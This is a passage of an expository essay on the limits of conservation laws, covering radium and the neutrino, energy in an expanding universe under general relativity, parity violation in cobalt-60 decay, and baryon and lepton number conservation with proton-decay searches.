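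This seems right, but it is hard to apply when someone has only just proposed a new form of energy and nobody knows how useful it will be. Three more definite conditions can help:

- The amount of energy is a fixed function of things that one can measure, such as a temperature or a speed.
- The same function works in other experiments, without new adjustments.
- Somebody can detect whatever carries the energy by some means other than noticing that energy is missing.

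Heat meets all three. The energy needed to warm a substance is its mass times the rise in temperature times a constant one can look up. In the closed case, the 0.017 joules that the damped bob lost in a minute should warm 80 grams of air by about 0.0003 degrees. In the 1840s, Joule warmed water by using electric currents, by forcing it through narrow holes, and by compressing air in a vessel immersed in it. Whichever method he used, he needed about 4.1 to 4.5 joules to warm a gram of water by one degree. The modern figure is 4.2.

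The carrier took longer to find. In 1867 the astronomer John Herschel complained that nobody had clearly shown what the supposed movements of molecules consisted of. About forty years later, Jean Perrin measured how molecules jostle tiny grains in water and calculated from the results how many molecules there are.

The neutrino at first looked much like the radiations that supposedly fed radium, since Pauli gave it whatever energy the electron lacked. But Pauli's particle had less freedom than that. As Davis (2003), in *A half-century with solar neutrinos*, notes, it had to carry away missing momentum and spin as well as energy. A particle with almost no mass and an energy $E$ has a momentum of very nearly

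$$p = \frac{E}{c}$$

so the missing energy determines how much momentum must also be missing. One can check this by measuring the electron and the recoiling nucleus. If the two amounts had not matched, a single neutrino could not have accounted for both.

Reines and Cowan detected the neutrino next to a reactor. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that they saw about three neutrino events an hour, and that the rate dropped significantly when the reactor was off. Their test did not depend on observing missing energy in beta decay. Davis later detected the same particle coming from the sun.

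The radiations that supposedly fed radium fail all three conditions. Their energy is assumed to equal whatever the radium gives off, no other substance responds to them, and there is no other evidence that they exist. Trying to block them with more radium, which is supposed to absorb them, would not settle the question, because a believer could always say that it absorbs too little to cast a noticeable shadow.

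William Ramsay had a better explanation, which Poincaré also described. Ramsay proposed that radium was slowly turning into something else and drawing on an enormous but finite store of energy, which he estimated would run out in 1,250 years. Poincaré joked that the matter would be settled in a few hundred years, but physicists could test the idea much sooner on other radioactive substances, such as radon, the gas that radium turns into, which loses half its activity in less than four days. Physicists can now calculate the energy of each decay from the mass that disappears, using $E=mc^2$, as they do for every other nuclear reaction.

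Not every entry in the energy balance is so secure, and physicists still disagree about whether gravity's own energy belongs there.

### What a limit excludes

Energy conservation can support a safety guarantee only in a form that could have turned out to be false. Suppose somebody promises that the clock's bob will not hit the side of the case unless it receives another 0.058 joules. The bob hits the case anyway, and they explain that it must have drawn on an unknown form of energy. This explanation preserves energy conservation, but it makes the promise compatible with any outcome. To rule anything out, the promise would have needed a definite list of the bob's possible energy sources and a way to measure how much each supplied.

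Such a list can easily be incomplete. A guard who keeps all outside disturbances away from the case may forget the weight that drives the clock. If the weight has a mass of 3 kilograms and a metre left to fall, it can supply about 29 joules, 500 times what the bob needs.

Radium shows that even experts can leave out a form of energy. Suppose a chemist in 1895 had guaranteed that a sealed gram of any substance would never give off more heat than a gram of burning coal, about 30,000 joules. Everything then known about chemical energy would have supported this. But a gram of radium gives off roughly 400 joules an hour, so it would have passed the limit in about three days and kept giving off heat for centuries. The guarantee would have failed without any violation of energy conservation, because the chemist had not counted the energy of atomic nuclei.

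Counting every known form of energy would avoid that mistake, but the limit would be too high to be useful. By $E=mc^2$, one gram of the bob contains 90 trillion joules. A useful limit has to leave out nearly all of this energy because nothing in the clock can release it. That knowledge has to come from what we know about metals, nuclei and clocks, not from energy conservation.

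## Energy in an expanding universe

Faint microwave light from the early universe fills all of space and is steadily losing energy. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, nothing has to receive this energy, so physicists are not looking for an unseen particle that carries it away. Energy still balances in every sufficiently small region, but the total for the whole universe need not stay constant.

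The light loses energy because the universe is expanding. Cosmologists describe the expansion by a scale factor $a$, which is 1 today and will reach 2 when the distances between remote galaxies have doubled. In *The Expanding Universe*, the cosmologist Tamara Davis (2025) works out how the energy changes in an imaginary box that is one metre wide today and whose walls move apart as the galaxies do.

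Photons enter the box as often as they leave it, so their number stays the same. But each photon's wavelength stretches in proportion to $a$, and its energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so the energy of the light falls as $1/a$. Matter at rest spreads out more thinly, but the amount in the box does not change. Vacuum energy is energy that empty space itself may have, and it is the leading explanation of why the expansion is speeding up. Its density stays the same however much space expands, so the amount in the box grows with the volume, as $a^3$. With Davis's figures for the contents of the universe, a doubling of $a$ has these effects:

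| Contents of the box | Energy today (joules) | Energy after doubling (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave light | $4.2\times10^{-14}$ | $2.1\times10^{-14}$ |
| Matter | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Vacuum energy | $5.8\times10^{-10}$ | $4.6\times10^{-9}$ |

The vacuum gains about 200,000 times as much energy as the light loses, so the light cannot be supplying it.

A gas that expands in a cylinder also loses energy, but it does so by pushing a piston, which gains what the gas loses. The energy $E$ in the cosmic box obeys the same formula as the gas:

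$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -p\,\frac{dV}{dt}$$

where $V$ is the volume and $p$ the pressure. The pressure of light is a third of its energy density, which gives the fall as $1/a$. Vacuum energy has a negative pressure, equal in size to its energy density, so its energy grows. Yet the box has no piston. On a large scale the universe is the same everywhere, so the neighbouring boxes have the same pressure and lose or gain energy at the same rate. If one box's loss were another's gain, some boxes would have to be different from the rest.

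Davis suggests that the photons do not really lose energy, because the observers who measure them are moving away from the source. Energy depends on the observer even in older physics. In *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics*, Tim Maudlin, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky describe two icy asteroids that collide, melting some of the ice. To somebody riding on either asteroid, all the energy that melted the ice came from the other one. Davis's suggestion accounts well for a single photon, but it does not explain the vacuum energy, whose density is the same for every observer.

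Davis mentions hints from recent surveys that the energy behind the accelerating expansion varies with time, so the figure for the vacuum may change. If its pressure were $-0.9$ times its energy density instead of $-1$, the energy in the box would still grow when $a$ doubled, but by a factor of 6.5 instead of 8.

### Why local balances give no total

In general relativity, the local conservation law for energy and momentum is

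$$\nabla_\mu T^{\mu\nu} = 0$$

Here $T^{\mu\nu}$ is the energy-momentum tensor, a table of numbers at each point that gives the density and flow of energy and momentum. The expression $\nabla_\mu T^{\mu\nu}$ is the sum of the tensor's rates of change in time and space, with corrections for the curvature of spacetime.

The local conservation law holds for every kind of matter, because the geometrical side of Einstein's equation satisfies it automatically and the matter side must equal the geometrical side. If general relativity is correct, any new force would have to obey the law too. The local law is therefore a good candidate for a constraint, even though total energy is not constant.

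Golovnev (2023), in *A Pamphlet against The Energy*, writes the corrections out:

$$\partial_\mu\!\left(\sqrt{-g}\,T^{\mu\nu}\right) = -\sqrt{-g}\;\Gamma^{\nu}_{\mu\lambda}T^{\mu\lambda}$$

The factor $\sqrt{-g}$ converts volumes on the coordinate grid into true volumes. If the right side were zero, this would be an ordinary balance equation. The term on the right, in which $\Gamma$ describes how the grid bends, acts like a source or a drain. In the expanding box, it produces the $-p\,dV/dt$. As Golovnev points out, the corresponding equation for electric charge has no such term, so total charge is constant.

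The term on the right is zero at any single point in coordinates that fall freely there, which is why energy balances in a small enough region. Weiss and Baez, in *Is Energy Conserved in General Relativity?*, explain why this does not make energy balance over a large region. The flow of energy and momentum through a surface is an arrow in spacetime, and arrows at different points have to be moved to the same point before they can be added.

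If you carry an arrow across a curved surface without turning it, its final direction depends on the route. An arrow that starts on the earth's equator pointing north can go straight to the north pole, or go a quarter of the way round the equator first. Its final directions on the two routes are at right angles. Direction also depends on the route in curved spacetime, so the sum of energy and momentum at different places has no definite value.

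### When there is a total

A symmetry in time removes the ambiguity. A Killing vector field, named after the mathematician Wilhelm Killing, is a set of arrows, one at each point of spacetime, along which one can slide everything slightly without changing any distance or duration. It is timelike if the arrows run from past to future, in directions that a material object could travel. Spacetime has a timelike Killing vector field if its geometry stays the same over time. The condition is

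$$\nabla_\mu\xi_\nu + \nabla_\nu\xi_\mu = 0$$

where $\xi$ stands for the arrows. Combining them with the energy-momentum tensor gives a current $J^\mu = T^{\mu\nu}\xi_\nu$, which has only one index, so its flow through a surface is an ordinary number. Because $T^{\mu\nu}$ is symmetric and satisfies the local law,

$$\nabla_\mu J^\mu = \tfrac12 T^{\mu\nu}\left(\nabla_\mu\xi_\nu + \nabla_\nu\xi_\mu\right) = 0$$

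and the total stays constant if nothing flows out at the edges. This is the curved-spacetime version of Noether's link between energy and time.

Flat spacetime has infinitely many such symmetries, one for each steadily moving observer, and therefore infinitely many conserved energies. Maudlin et al. point out that the actual universe has no such symmetry. The spacetime around a lone, unchanging star has one, which is why energy conservation works well for light climbing away from the sun.

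The symmetry is enough to conserve energy but not always necessary, because the product on the right can be zero even if the bracket is not. This is why matter without pressure keeps its energy in the expanding box. *Is energy conserved in general relativity?* (Aoki, 2025) gives another case, a model of a star collapsing into a black hole, in which the geometry changes but the total energy does not.

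Total energy can also be defined if spacetime becomes flat far from the system. Physicists can then find the energy of a star from its gravitational pull on distant objects, without specifying where the energy is. The real universe does not become flat far away, because it has galaxies in every direction and is expanding. But a star can be so far from everything else that the idealisation gives accurate results.

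The idealisation can also mislead. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation, and many physicists infer that black holes must shrink, since the energy has to come from somewhere. Chua (2025), in *Not Quite Killing It*, finds a difficulty in this inference. The symmetry that guarantees a conserved energy holds only if the geometry stays the same over time, but a black hole cannot shrink unless the geometry changes.

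The usual defence is that the geometry changes so slowly that the symmetry nearly holds. Chua objects that nobody has yet suitably defined an "approximately Killing" field. Chua does not deny that black holes evaporate, and other arguments for evaporation do not depend on a global energy total. But the case shows that treating global energy conservation as a law without exceptions can lead to mistakes.

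### Einstein's energy of the gravitational field

Einstein wanted to restore a constant total by including the energy of gravity itself. He added a quantity $t^{\mu\nu}$ to the energy of matter, chosen so that

$$\partial_\mu\!\left[\sqrt{-g}\,\left(T^{\mu\nu} + t^{\mu\nu}\right)\right] = 0$$

This equation has no leftover term. In the expanding universe, one could then say that the light's energy turns into gravitational energy.

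The difficulty is that $t^{\mu\nu}$ is a pseudotensor, so it can be zero in one coordinate system and nonzero in another. The components of a tensor also change with the coordinates, but by a rule that keeps the thing they describe the same, so a tensor that is zero in one coordinate system is zero in all of them. A person in a freely falling lift feels no gravity, and $t^{\mu\nu}$ is zero at their location in coordinates that fall with the lift, but generally not in coordinates fixed to the building. In 1918 Erwin Schrödinger found coordinates in which the space around a star contained no gravitational energy. Hans Bauer found that switching to polar coordinates gave gravitational energy to empty, flat space.

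An exchange among Einstein, Hilbert, Klein and Noether centred on this problem. In *Noether's Theorems and Energy in General Relativity*, De Haro (2021) traces the pseudotensor to Einstein's drafts from before 1915, when he was using energy conservation to guide his search for the right equations. Hilbert's paper of November 1915 contained an "energy vector" whose meaning was even less clear. In 1916 Noether analysed both versions in a manuscript that is now lost.

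Klein complained that the new conservation law had no physical content, because one could derive it without directly using the equations of motion. Similarly, the climbs and descents on any walk that returns to its start add up to zero, whatever the landscape. Hilbert and Noether agreed that such laws were "improper". Noether's second theorem explains them. It applies to symmetries that contain arbitrary functions, and general relativity has such a symmetry because one can relabel the points of spacetime in any smooth way.

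Einstein answered in 1918 that one should consider the total energy of a closed system. He showed that this total is constant and matches the mass a distant observer would measure. According to the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 7*, he complained that "nearly all my colleagues still raise objections". That June, Klein wrote to him that the argument was easy to follow but unconvincing. About three weeks later, Klein found a version he accepted.

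Klein's charge that the conservation laws are empty resembles Poincaré's, but seems too strong. Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, points out that Einstein's equations are logically equivalent to the conservation laws built from pseudotensors. The laws therefore exclude whatever the equations exclude. However, they do not supply an amount of gravitational energy at each place that everybody can agree on.

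### Does gravity have energy?

In 1979 astronomers reported that the orbit of two stars in a binary pulsar was speeding up at a rate within a few per cent of Einstein's prediction. Most physicists explain this by saying gravitational waves carry energy away from the stars. Aoki replies that Einstein's equations already imply that the orbit shrinks, so the stars can lose energy without anything carrying it away. Both accounts predict the same orbit, so this observation doesn't favor either.

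Hoefer (2000), in *Energy conservation in GTR*, argues that physicists should give up the concept of gravitational energy, and with it the claim that energy is conserved in general relativity. He objects that the pseudotensors used to represent gravitational energy depend on coordinates, and that there are many of them, with nothing to pick out the right one. He also objects that total energy is well defined only in a universe that becomes flat far away, and ours does not.

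The philosopher James Read answers that physicists use coordinates harmlessly all the time and every theory relies on idealisations. A star can be nearly isolated even if the universe is not flat. Patrick Duerr, who sides with Hoefer, thinks this misses the difficulty. Resetting a clock or changing its rate is only a change of convention, but it can change how much gravitational energy a pseudotensor assigns to a region.

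De Haro has a better answer to the objection that there are too many pseudotensors. Noether's theorem fixes the pseudotensor once one chooses the action, including its boundary terms, so choosing a pseudotensor amounts to choosing boundary conditions. De Haro also defends "quasi-local" energies, which are defined for a closed surface instead of at points and require a symmetry only at that surface. Aoki objects that these energies also depend on one's choices, and that they vanish for a closed universe, which has no boundary.

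Pitts (2009), in *Gauge-Invariant Localization of Infinitely Many Gravitational Energies from All Possible Auxiliary Structures*, accepts all the pseudotensors at once. Each coordinate system has its own time symmetry and therefore its own conserved energy. Most people conclude that if there are infinitely many gravitational energies, none of them can be real. Pitts compares this to hearing that George is healthy and, in Spanish, that Jorge is ill. The two statements conflict only if George and Jorge are the same man. Pitts collects the energies into one infinite set. Changing coordinates turns one member of the set into another but leaves the whole set unchanged.

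This is consistent, but it loses much of what made energy useful. A guard who wants to know how much energy is available in a room gets little help from an infinite set of answers without a reason to use one of them.

Lam (2011), in *Gravitational and Nongravitational Energy*, connects gravitational energy with the need for background structures, such as a flat region far away. Jacobs and Read (2025), in *Absolute representations and modern physics*, argue that a correct formulation of the physics can represent gravitational energy without depending on any particular point of view. Physicists keep proposing new definitions, as in *Covariant Energy Momentum Tensor in General Relativity by Generalized Canonical Method* (2026).

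Whether people think gravity has energy depends partly on how special they think gravity is. *What Represents Space-time?* (2022), also by Pitts, notes that Richard Feynman connected doubts about gravitational energy with the idea that gravity is unlike other forces. Someone who thinks of gravity as one more field will expect it to have energy, as light does, while someone who thinks of it as the shape of spacetime may not.

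Hoefer seems to be right that gravitational energy has no single, measurable value at each place. His opponents are right that total energy is useful for describing nearly isolated systems. Neither side has found a total for the expanding universe that all observers would agree on.

### A different constant

Aoki, Tetsuya Onogi and Shuichi Yokoyama have looked for a conserved quantity other than energy. Aoki (2022), in *Do we know how to define energy in general relativity?*, shows how it works in the expanding box. The energy $E$ of the contents changes, so one multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ that changes in the opposite direction:

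$$S = \beta E, \qquad \frac{\dot\beta}{\beta} = \frac{3p}{\rho}\,\frac{\dot a}{a}$$

where $\rho$ is the energy density. For light, $p/\rho$ is a third, so $\beta$ grows in proportion to $a$ while $E$ falls as $1/a$. When $a$ doubles, the energy halves, $\beta$ doubles and $S$ stays the same.

This looks like the constant $G$ of the damped pendulum, which also multiplied a shrinking energy by a growing factor. But $S$ has a clearer meaning, because one can read it as the entropy of the light and $\beta$ as the inverse of its temperature, which will fall from 2.7 to about 1.4 degrees above absolute zero. Aoki admits that there is no such interpretation yet for spacetimes in general.

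The 2025 version covers more cases by following the paths of matter through spacetime. For separate particles, the conserved quantity can be their number or their total mass, depending on the setup. If this quantity is never negative, its conservation rules out a star appearing from empty space, which energy conservation no longer does. However, the result for particles is a hedged law because it assumes they interact only through gravity. It would not apply to radium, whose atoms break up and lose mass.

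### How large the exception is on earth

The universe expands by about $7\times10^{-11}$ of its size each year. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses $3.2\times10^{15}$ joules in a year. If all that energy were stored as light and then stretched with the universe for another year, it would lose about 230,000 joules, enough to bring two-thirds of a litre of water to the boil. This is a generous upper limit on the energy a data centre of that size could lose to expansion in a year.

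The real effect would be far smaller. Light crosses a 100-metre hall in about a third of a millionth of a second. Even if the hall were expanding with the universe, the light would lose less than one part in $10^{24}$ of its energy.

The hall does not expand either, because electrical forces between its atoms hold it at a fixed size. If it expanded with the universe, it would grow by 7 nanometres a year. Gravity likewise keeps the earth and the solar system from expanding. Davis expects even the nearest galaxies to stay together with ours while the rest recede out of sight.

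Vacuum energy does not threaten the clock either. If the case has a volume of 0.1 cubic metres, it contains about $6\times10^{-11}$ joules of vacuum energy, about a billionth of the 0.058 joules the bob needs to reach the side. This amount stays constant because the case does not expand.

The dispute over gravitational energy is also of little consequence at this scale. Aoki compares two definitions of a star's energy and finds that they can differ by as much as 68 per cent of its mass if the star is extremely compact. When gravity is weak, the difference is just the star's Newtonian gravitational energy. For a ball of mass $M$ and radius $R$, this has the size

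$$\frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

where $G$ is now Newton's gravitational constant. If a data centre weighed 100,000 tonnes and formed a ball 100 metres in radius, the result would be 4,000 joules, or about one food calorie.

Maudlin and his co-authors conclude that physicists must give up exact global conservation of energy but can keep approximate local conservation. Spacetime is very close to flat at the scale of a laboratory. It is not so flat around the whole earth, but its geometry there hardly changes with time, so one can still define an energy that is nearly conserved. They compare the law to Euclid's geometry, which is never exactly true of real space but which builders have used successfully for thousands of years.

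A laboratory can manage without a general definition of an approximate symmetry, so Chua's objection, which questions whether anyone can give one, does not affect it. Such a definition would matter for black holes. In a laboratory, one can choose a set of arrows $\xi$ that suits the building, such as the direction in which its own clocks advance. The expression $\frac12 T^{\mu\nu}(\nabla_\mu\xi_\nu+\nabla_\nu\xi_\mu)$ then gives the error in energy conservation. Chua likewise finds that most applications of general relativity do not depend on a general definition.

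Maudlin and his co-authors also doubt that energy is always conserved locally. Einstein's equations require energy to balance at every point, so they cannot always hold if quantum measurements can upset that balance. Any such exception would have to fall within the limits that experiments on collapse theories have set.

Ordinary errors in measuring a data centre's energy use are much larger than any of these effects. An electricity meter accurate to half a per cent leaves up to $1.6\times10^{13}$ joules a year uncertain in a 100-megawatt supply, about 70 million times the loss in the generous estimate.

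## Parity, baryon number and electric charge

In 1956 physicists trusted mirror symmetry about as much as they trusted energy conservation, but by January 1957 an experiment had shown that it fails. Nobody has seen a violation of the conservation of electric charge or of baryon number, which is the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles. Almost every physicist expects charge conservation to be exact, but many expect that baryon number can change. Direct tests don't explain this difference, because searches for particle decay set a much tighter limit on changes in baryon number than on changes in charge.

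### Mirror symmetry and the weak force

Mirror symmetry, which physicists call parity symmetry, means that the mirror image of any process can also happen, and just as often. A mirror-image copy of the pendulum clock would keep the same time, though its hands would turn anticlockwise. Noether's theorem does not cover reflections, but in quantum mechanics mirror symmetry still leads to a conservation law. Each kind of particle has a parity of $+1$ or $-1$, and the overall parity must be the same before and after a reaction.

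NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics* describes the puzzle that made physicists question parity conservation. The K meson, a short-lived particle, seemed to come in two versions, one decaying into two pions and the other into three. The two-pion and three-pion states have opposite parity here, so if parity was conserved, the two versions had to be different particles. But they matched in every other way, including mass and lifetime.

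In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, Lee and Yang (1956) considered the simpler possibility that there was only one particle and that the weak force, which makes it decay, did not conserve parity. They found that experiments had confirmed mirror symmetry very accurately for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but that for the weak force it was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

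This was surprising, because the weak force also causes beta decay, which physicists had studied for decades. Lee and Yang worked out why those studies had not tested parity conservation. Suppose the weak force has a part of strength $C$ that respects mirror symmetry and a part of strength $C'$ that violates it when both are present. Every result so far depended on $|C|^2 + |C'|^2$, so physicists could not have distinguished a force with both parts from a force with only one. The violation appears only in the product $CC'$, which affects only quantities that change sign in a mirror, such as an electron's momentum along the spin of the nucleus that emitted it.

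To see why that quantity matters, picture a nucleus that spins about a vertical axis above a mirror lying on the floor. Its reflection spins the same way round, but an electron that leaves upwards has a reflection that leaves downwards. If mirror images are equally likely, as many electrons must leave upwards as downwards. Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and counting the electrons at each angle $\theta$ from the spin. A small counter at that angle should receive a number proportional to

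$$1 + a\cos\theta$$

and any value of $a$ other than zero would prove that parity is not conserved.

Pauli, who had been right that energy is conserved in beta decay, expected parity to be conserved too. *October 1956* (2022), a history article from the American Physical Society, quotes him as saying he did not believe "that the Lord is a weak left-hander". Two days later he heard about the first results from Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment and wrote to ask how certain the news was.

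### Cobalt-60

Wu, a physicist at Columbia University, worked with a low-temperature group at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. The group grew a layer containing cobalt-60, about a twentieth of a millimetre thick, on a crystal of cerium magnesium nitrate. At ordinary temperatures, heat keeps nuclei pointing in random directions, so the group cooled the layer to 0.003 degrees above absolute zero. A coil around the apparatus then produced a vertical magnetic field that lined up the nuclei.

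For *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (1957), Wu, Ambler and colleagues had to put the electron counter inside the cold vessel because electrons could not get through its walls. They placed a small anthracene crystal 2 centimetres above the cobalt. It flashed when an electron hit it, and a transparent rod four feet long carried the flashes to a light detector at the top. Cobalt-60 also emits gamma rays, more in some directions than others when the nuclei line up, so the team could use two gamma-ray counters outside the vessel to tell how well the nuclei were aligned.

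With the field in one direction, the electron count started high and fell as the crystal warmed up. With the field reversed, it started low and rose to the same final level. In both cases the effect disappeared after about six minutes, when the gamma rays showed that the nuclei had lost their alignment. More electrons left opposite to the nuclear spin than along it.

The size of $a$ was about 0.4. The gamma rays showed that the nuclei were only about 60 per cent aligned, so with perfect alignment the size of $a$ would have been at least about 0.7. At that value, a counter directly opposite to the spin would receive nearly six times as many electrons as one directly along it.

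The magnetic field might have bent the electrons' paths and created a false asymmetry. To check this, Wu and colleagues dried a drop of cobalt solution on a plastic disk in the same housing. The magnetic conditions were the same, but the cobalt stayed too warm for its nuclei to line up, and the asymmetry disappeared. NIST adds that cobalt-58, which emits positrons instead of electrons, gave the opposite result, with more positrons along the spin. At about the same time, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich found a large asymmetry in the decay of muons, heavier relatives of the electron.

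Even then, physicists could have kept mirror symmetry. Lee and Yang had pointed out that there might be two kinds of proton, left-handed and right-handed, with opposite asymmetries. The laws would then be symmetrical overall, and laboratories would see an asymmetry only because nearly all the protons around us are of one kind. Without independent evidence of the other protons, this would have been like explaining radium's heat by unknown radiations. Physicists instead wrote the asymmetry into their theory of the weak force.

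The result with cobalt-58 suggested that a mirror image would obey the same laws if one also swapped matter for antimatter, and for a few years this seemed to be true. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues found that K mesons slightly violate that symmetry too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theorem still guarantees symmetry under the combination of a reflection, a swap of matter for antimatter and a reversal of time. But the theorem assumes the symmetries of special relativity, among other premises.

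Lee and Yang saw no reason in principle why left and right should be equivalent. They also asked whether the weak force might break other conservation laws, and judged that charge, energy, momentum and the number of "heavy particles", now called baryon number, "appear to be inviolate".

### Why baryon number seems to be conserved

A proton or neutron has a baryon number of 1, and each of the three quarks inside it has one third. If baryon number never changes, a proton cannot decay, because it is the lightest particle with any baryon number. Modern particle physics offers an explanation for the conservation of baryon number that does not treat it as a basic law.

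The Standard Model is the theory of all known particles and all known forces except gravity. Most physicists regard it as an effective theory, which is accurate up to some energy, with small corrections from unknown physics above it. Its Lagrangian is a sum of terms, each a product of fields, and one can work out how small a correction is from its units. In units where the speed of light and $\hbar$ are 1, every term must have the units of energy to the fourth power. A field for quarks or for leptons (electrons, neutrinos and their relatives) contributes $\frac32$ powers of energy. If the fields in a term contribute $d$ powers altogether, its coefficient must supply the rest:

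$$\frac{1}{M^{d-4}}$$

where $M$ is the energy at which the unknown physics appears. In a process at energy $E$, such a term typically has an effect of about $(E/M)^{d-4}$ relative to the leading terms, which have $d$ of 4 or less.

Physicists call a symmetry accidental when the available fields cannot be combined into a leading term that breaks it. *Lectures on Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2015) gives mirror symmetry in electromagnetism as an example. No leading term made from electrons and photons can break it, but a term with $d=6$ can. So the accuracy of mirror symmetry in electromagnetism was not good evidence that the weak force would respect it.

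Baryon number is another example, because no leading term can change it even though the theory does not assume its conservation. Quarks carry a charge of the strong force, called colour, which must cancel in every term. The simplest way to cancel colour while changing baryon number is to combine three quarks. But the laws can look the same in every direction only if particles like quarks and leptons enter each term in even numbers, so the term also needs a lepton. These four fields contribute $4\times\frac32 = 6$ powers of energy, so the coefficient is $1/M^2$ and the term is not a leading one.

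Reece (2023) says in *TASI Lectures* that physicists have long preferred finding an accidental symmetry to assuming a nearly exact one without explanation. This seems reasonable, because an accidental symmetry follows from the list of particles and forces, which physicists need anyway.

### How long a proton might last

Grand unified theories treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as parts of a single force. In these theories quarks and leptons are varieties of one kind of particle, and very heavy force particles can turn one into the other. A proton could then decay into a positron and a neutral pion, and $M$ would be the mass of the heavy particles. It is usually put near $10^{16}$ GeV, where the strengths of the three forces would become equal. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and the proton's rest energy is 0.94 GeV.)

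In quantum mechanics, one finds a rate by squaring an amplitude. Here the amplitude is proportional to $\alpha/M^2$, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of the unified force, so the rate is proportional to $\alpha^2/M^4$. A rate has units of energy when $\hbar$ is 1, and the only other energy involved is the proton's own, $m_p$. It must therefore enter as the fifth power, which gives a lifetime of

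$$\tau \sim \frac{M^4}{\alpha^2 m_p^5}$$

With $M = 10^{16}$ GeV and $\alpha = 0.04$, this is about $9\times10^{66}$ GeV$^{-1}$. Since 1 GeV$^{-1}$ is $6.6\times10^{-25}$ seconds, the lifetime is about $6\times10^{42}$ seconds, or $2\times10^{35}$ years. A slightly weaker force, with $\alpha = 0.025$, would make it $5\times10^{35}$ years. The universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old.

Such estimates are rough. A more detailed formula in *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) gives $10^{35}$ years for the same mass and $\alpha = 0.04$. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) leaves out $\alpha$ but includes a numerical factor, and gets about $10^{34}$ years. The mass matters far more than these details, because halving the mass divides the lifetime by 16.

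The decay rate also depends strongly on the units of the term. In some theories with extra particles, a term with $d=5$ can change baryon number. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* gives the resulting decay rate as $m_p^3/(16\pi M^2)$, which for $M = 10^{16}$ GeV means a proton lifetime of about 130 years. A human body would then give off roughly a gigawatt of heat. Theories of this kind have to explain why the term is missing or has a tiny coefficient.

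### Looking for a decaying proton

Physicists can look for proton decay by watching a great many protons for a few years, since nobody can watch one for $10^{35}$ years. Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water 1,000 metres under a mountain in Japan, has more than 11,000 light sensors on its inner wall. A proton that decayed there would send out a positron and a pion in opposite directions. The positron and the gamma rays from the pion's decay would produce rings of light on the sensors, and their energies would add up to the proton's.

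In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) analysed data equivalent to watching a thousand tonnes of water for 450 years, and found no decays into a positron and a pion. That much water contains $3.3\times10^{32}$ protons, so the data covered $1.5\times10^{35}$ proton-years. If 2.3 decays had been expected, the chance of seeing none would have been 10 per cent, so a detector that caught every decay would put the lifetime above $6.5\times10^{34}$ years with 90 per cent confidence. The real detector misses many, partly because the pion can interact inside an oxygen nucleus before escaping, and the actual limit is $2.4\times10^{34}$ years. For decays into a muon and a pion, the limit is $1.6\times10^{34}$ years.

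Each of these limits applies to only one kind of decay. A proton might decay mostly in some way that nobody has looked for, so the Super-Kamiokande team keeps searching for other kinds. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for a positron with two pions. They found one candidate, about as many as expected from neutrinos that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, and put the lifetime above $7.2\times10^{33}$ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) sets a limit of $1.72\times10^{33}$ years for a positron with a massless particle that leaves no trace.

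By the detailed formula, the limit for decay into a positron and one pion means that $M$ is at least $0.7\times10^{16}$ GeV. The lifetime estimated for $10^{16}$ GeV is still slightly out of reach. According to *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), a successor called Hyper-Kamiokande will start in 2028 with more than eight times the sensitive mass, and should eventually reach about $10^{35}$ years. But a fivefold improvement in the lifetime limit raises the limit on $M$ by a factor of only 1.5, and a search that finds nothing will never show that baryon number conservation is exact.

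The Standard Model itself does not conserve baryon number exactly. Gerard 't Hooft found in 1976 that the fields of the weak force can rearrange in a way that creates or destroys quarks and leptons together. Physicists call this an anomaly, because the classical equations have a symmetry that the full quantum theory lacks. Each such event changes baryon number by three, so it cannot make a single proton decay. The rate contains a factor of roughly $e^{-4\pi/\alpha_w}$, where $\alpha_w$ is the strength of the weak force. With $\alpha_w$ near $1/30$, this factor is about $10^{-164}$, which makes the events far too rare to observe. In the very hot early universe, however, they would have been common.

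### Lepton number

Lepton number is the number of electrons, neutrinos and related particles minus the number of their antiparticles. Reece explains that anomalies leave the difference between baryon number and lepton number unchanged, because they change both by the same amount. The leading terms of the Standard Model also conserve lepton number, but this accidental symmetry is weaker because a term with $d=5$ can break it. That term combines two lepton fields with two copies of the Higgs field, each copy contributing one power of energy.

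That term would give neutrinos a mass of about $v^2/M$, where $v$, a measure of the Higgs field's strength in empty space, is 174 GeV. If $M$ is $10^{15}$ GeV, the mass is about 0.03 electronvolts, close to what neutrino experiments suggest. The agreement is encouraging, but neutrinos could also get their mass in a way that conserves lepton number.

A rare kind of nuclear decay could show whether lepton number can change. In double beta decay, two neutrons in a nucleus turn into protons at the same time and emit two electrons and two antineutrinos, whose lepton numbers cancel. If lepton number can change, the nucleus might sometimes emit only the two electrons. Their combined energy would then always be the same, 2.04 million electronvolts for germanium-76, because there would be no antineutrinos to carry off a varying share, as they do in the ordinary decay.

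*Results of the LEGEND-200 experiment* (2025) reports no sign of such decays in germanium detectors. Combined with data from two earlier experiments, the results put the half-life above $1.9\times10^{26}$ years. A planned version with up to a tonne of germanium is intended to detect the decay even if its half-life is longer than $10^{28}$ years. If light neutrinos cause the decay, its rate depends on the square of an average of their masses, so a half-life limit 50 times longer would tighten the limit on that average only about sevenfold. The contributions of the different neutrinos can also partly cancel. Lepton number could therefore be violated even if the half-life is very long, though a single convincing peak would be enough to prove the violation.

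### Electric charge

Charge conservation has a different basis. Two of Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, are

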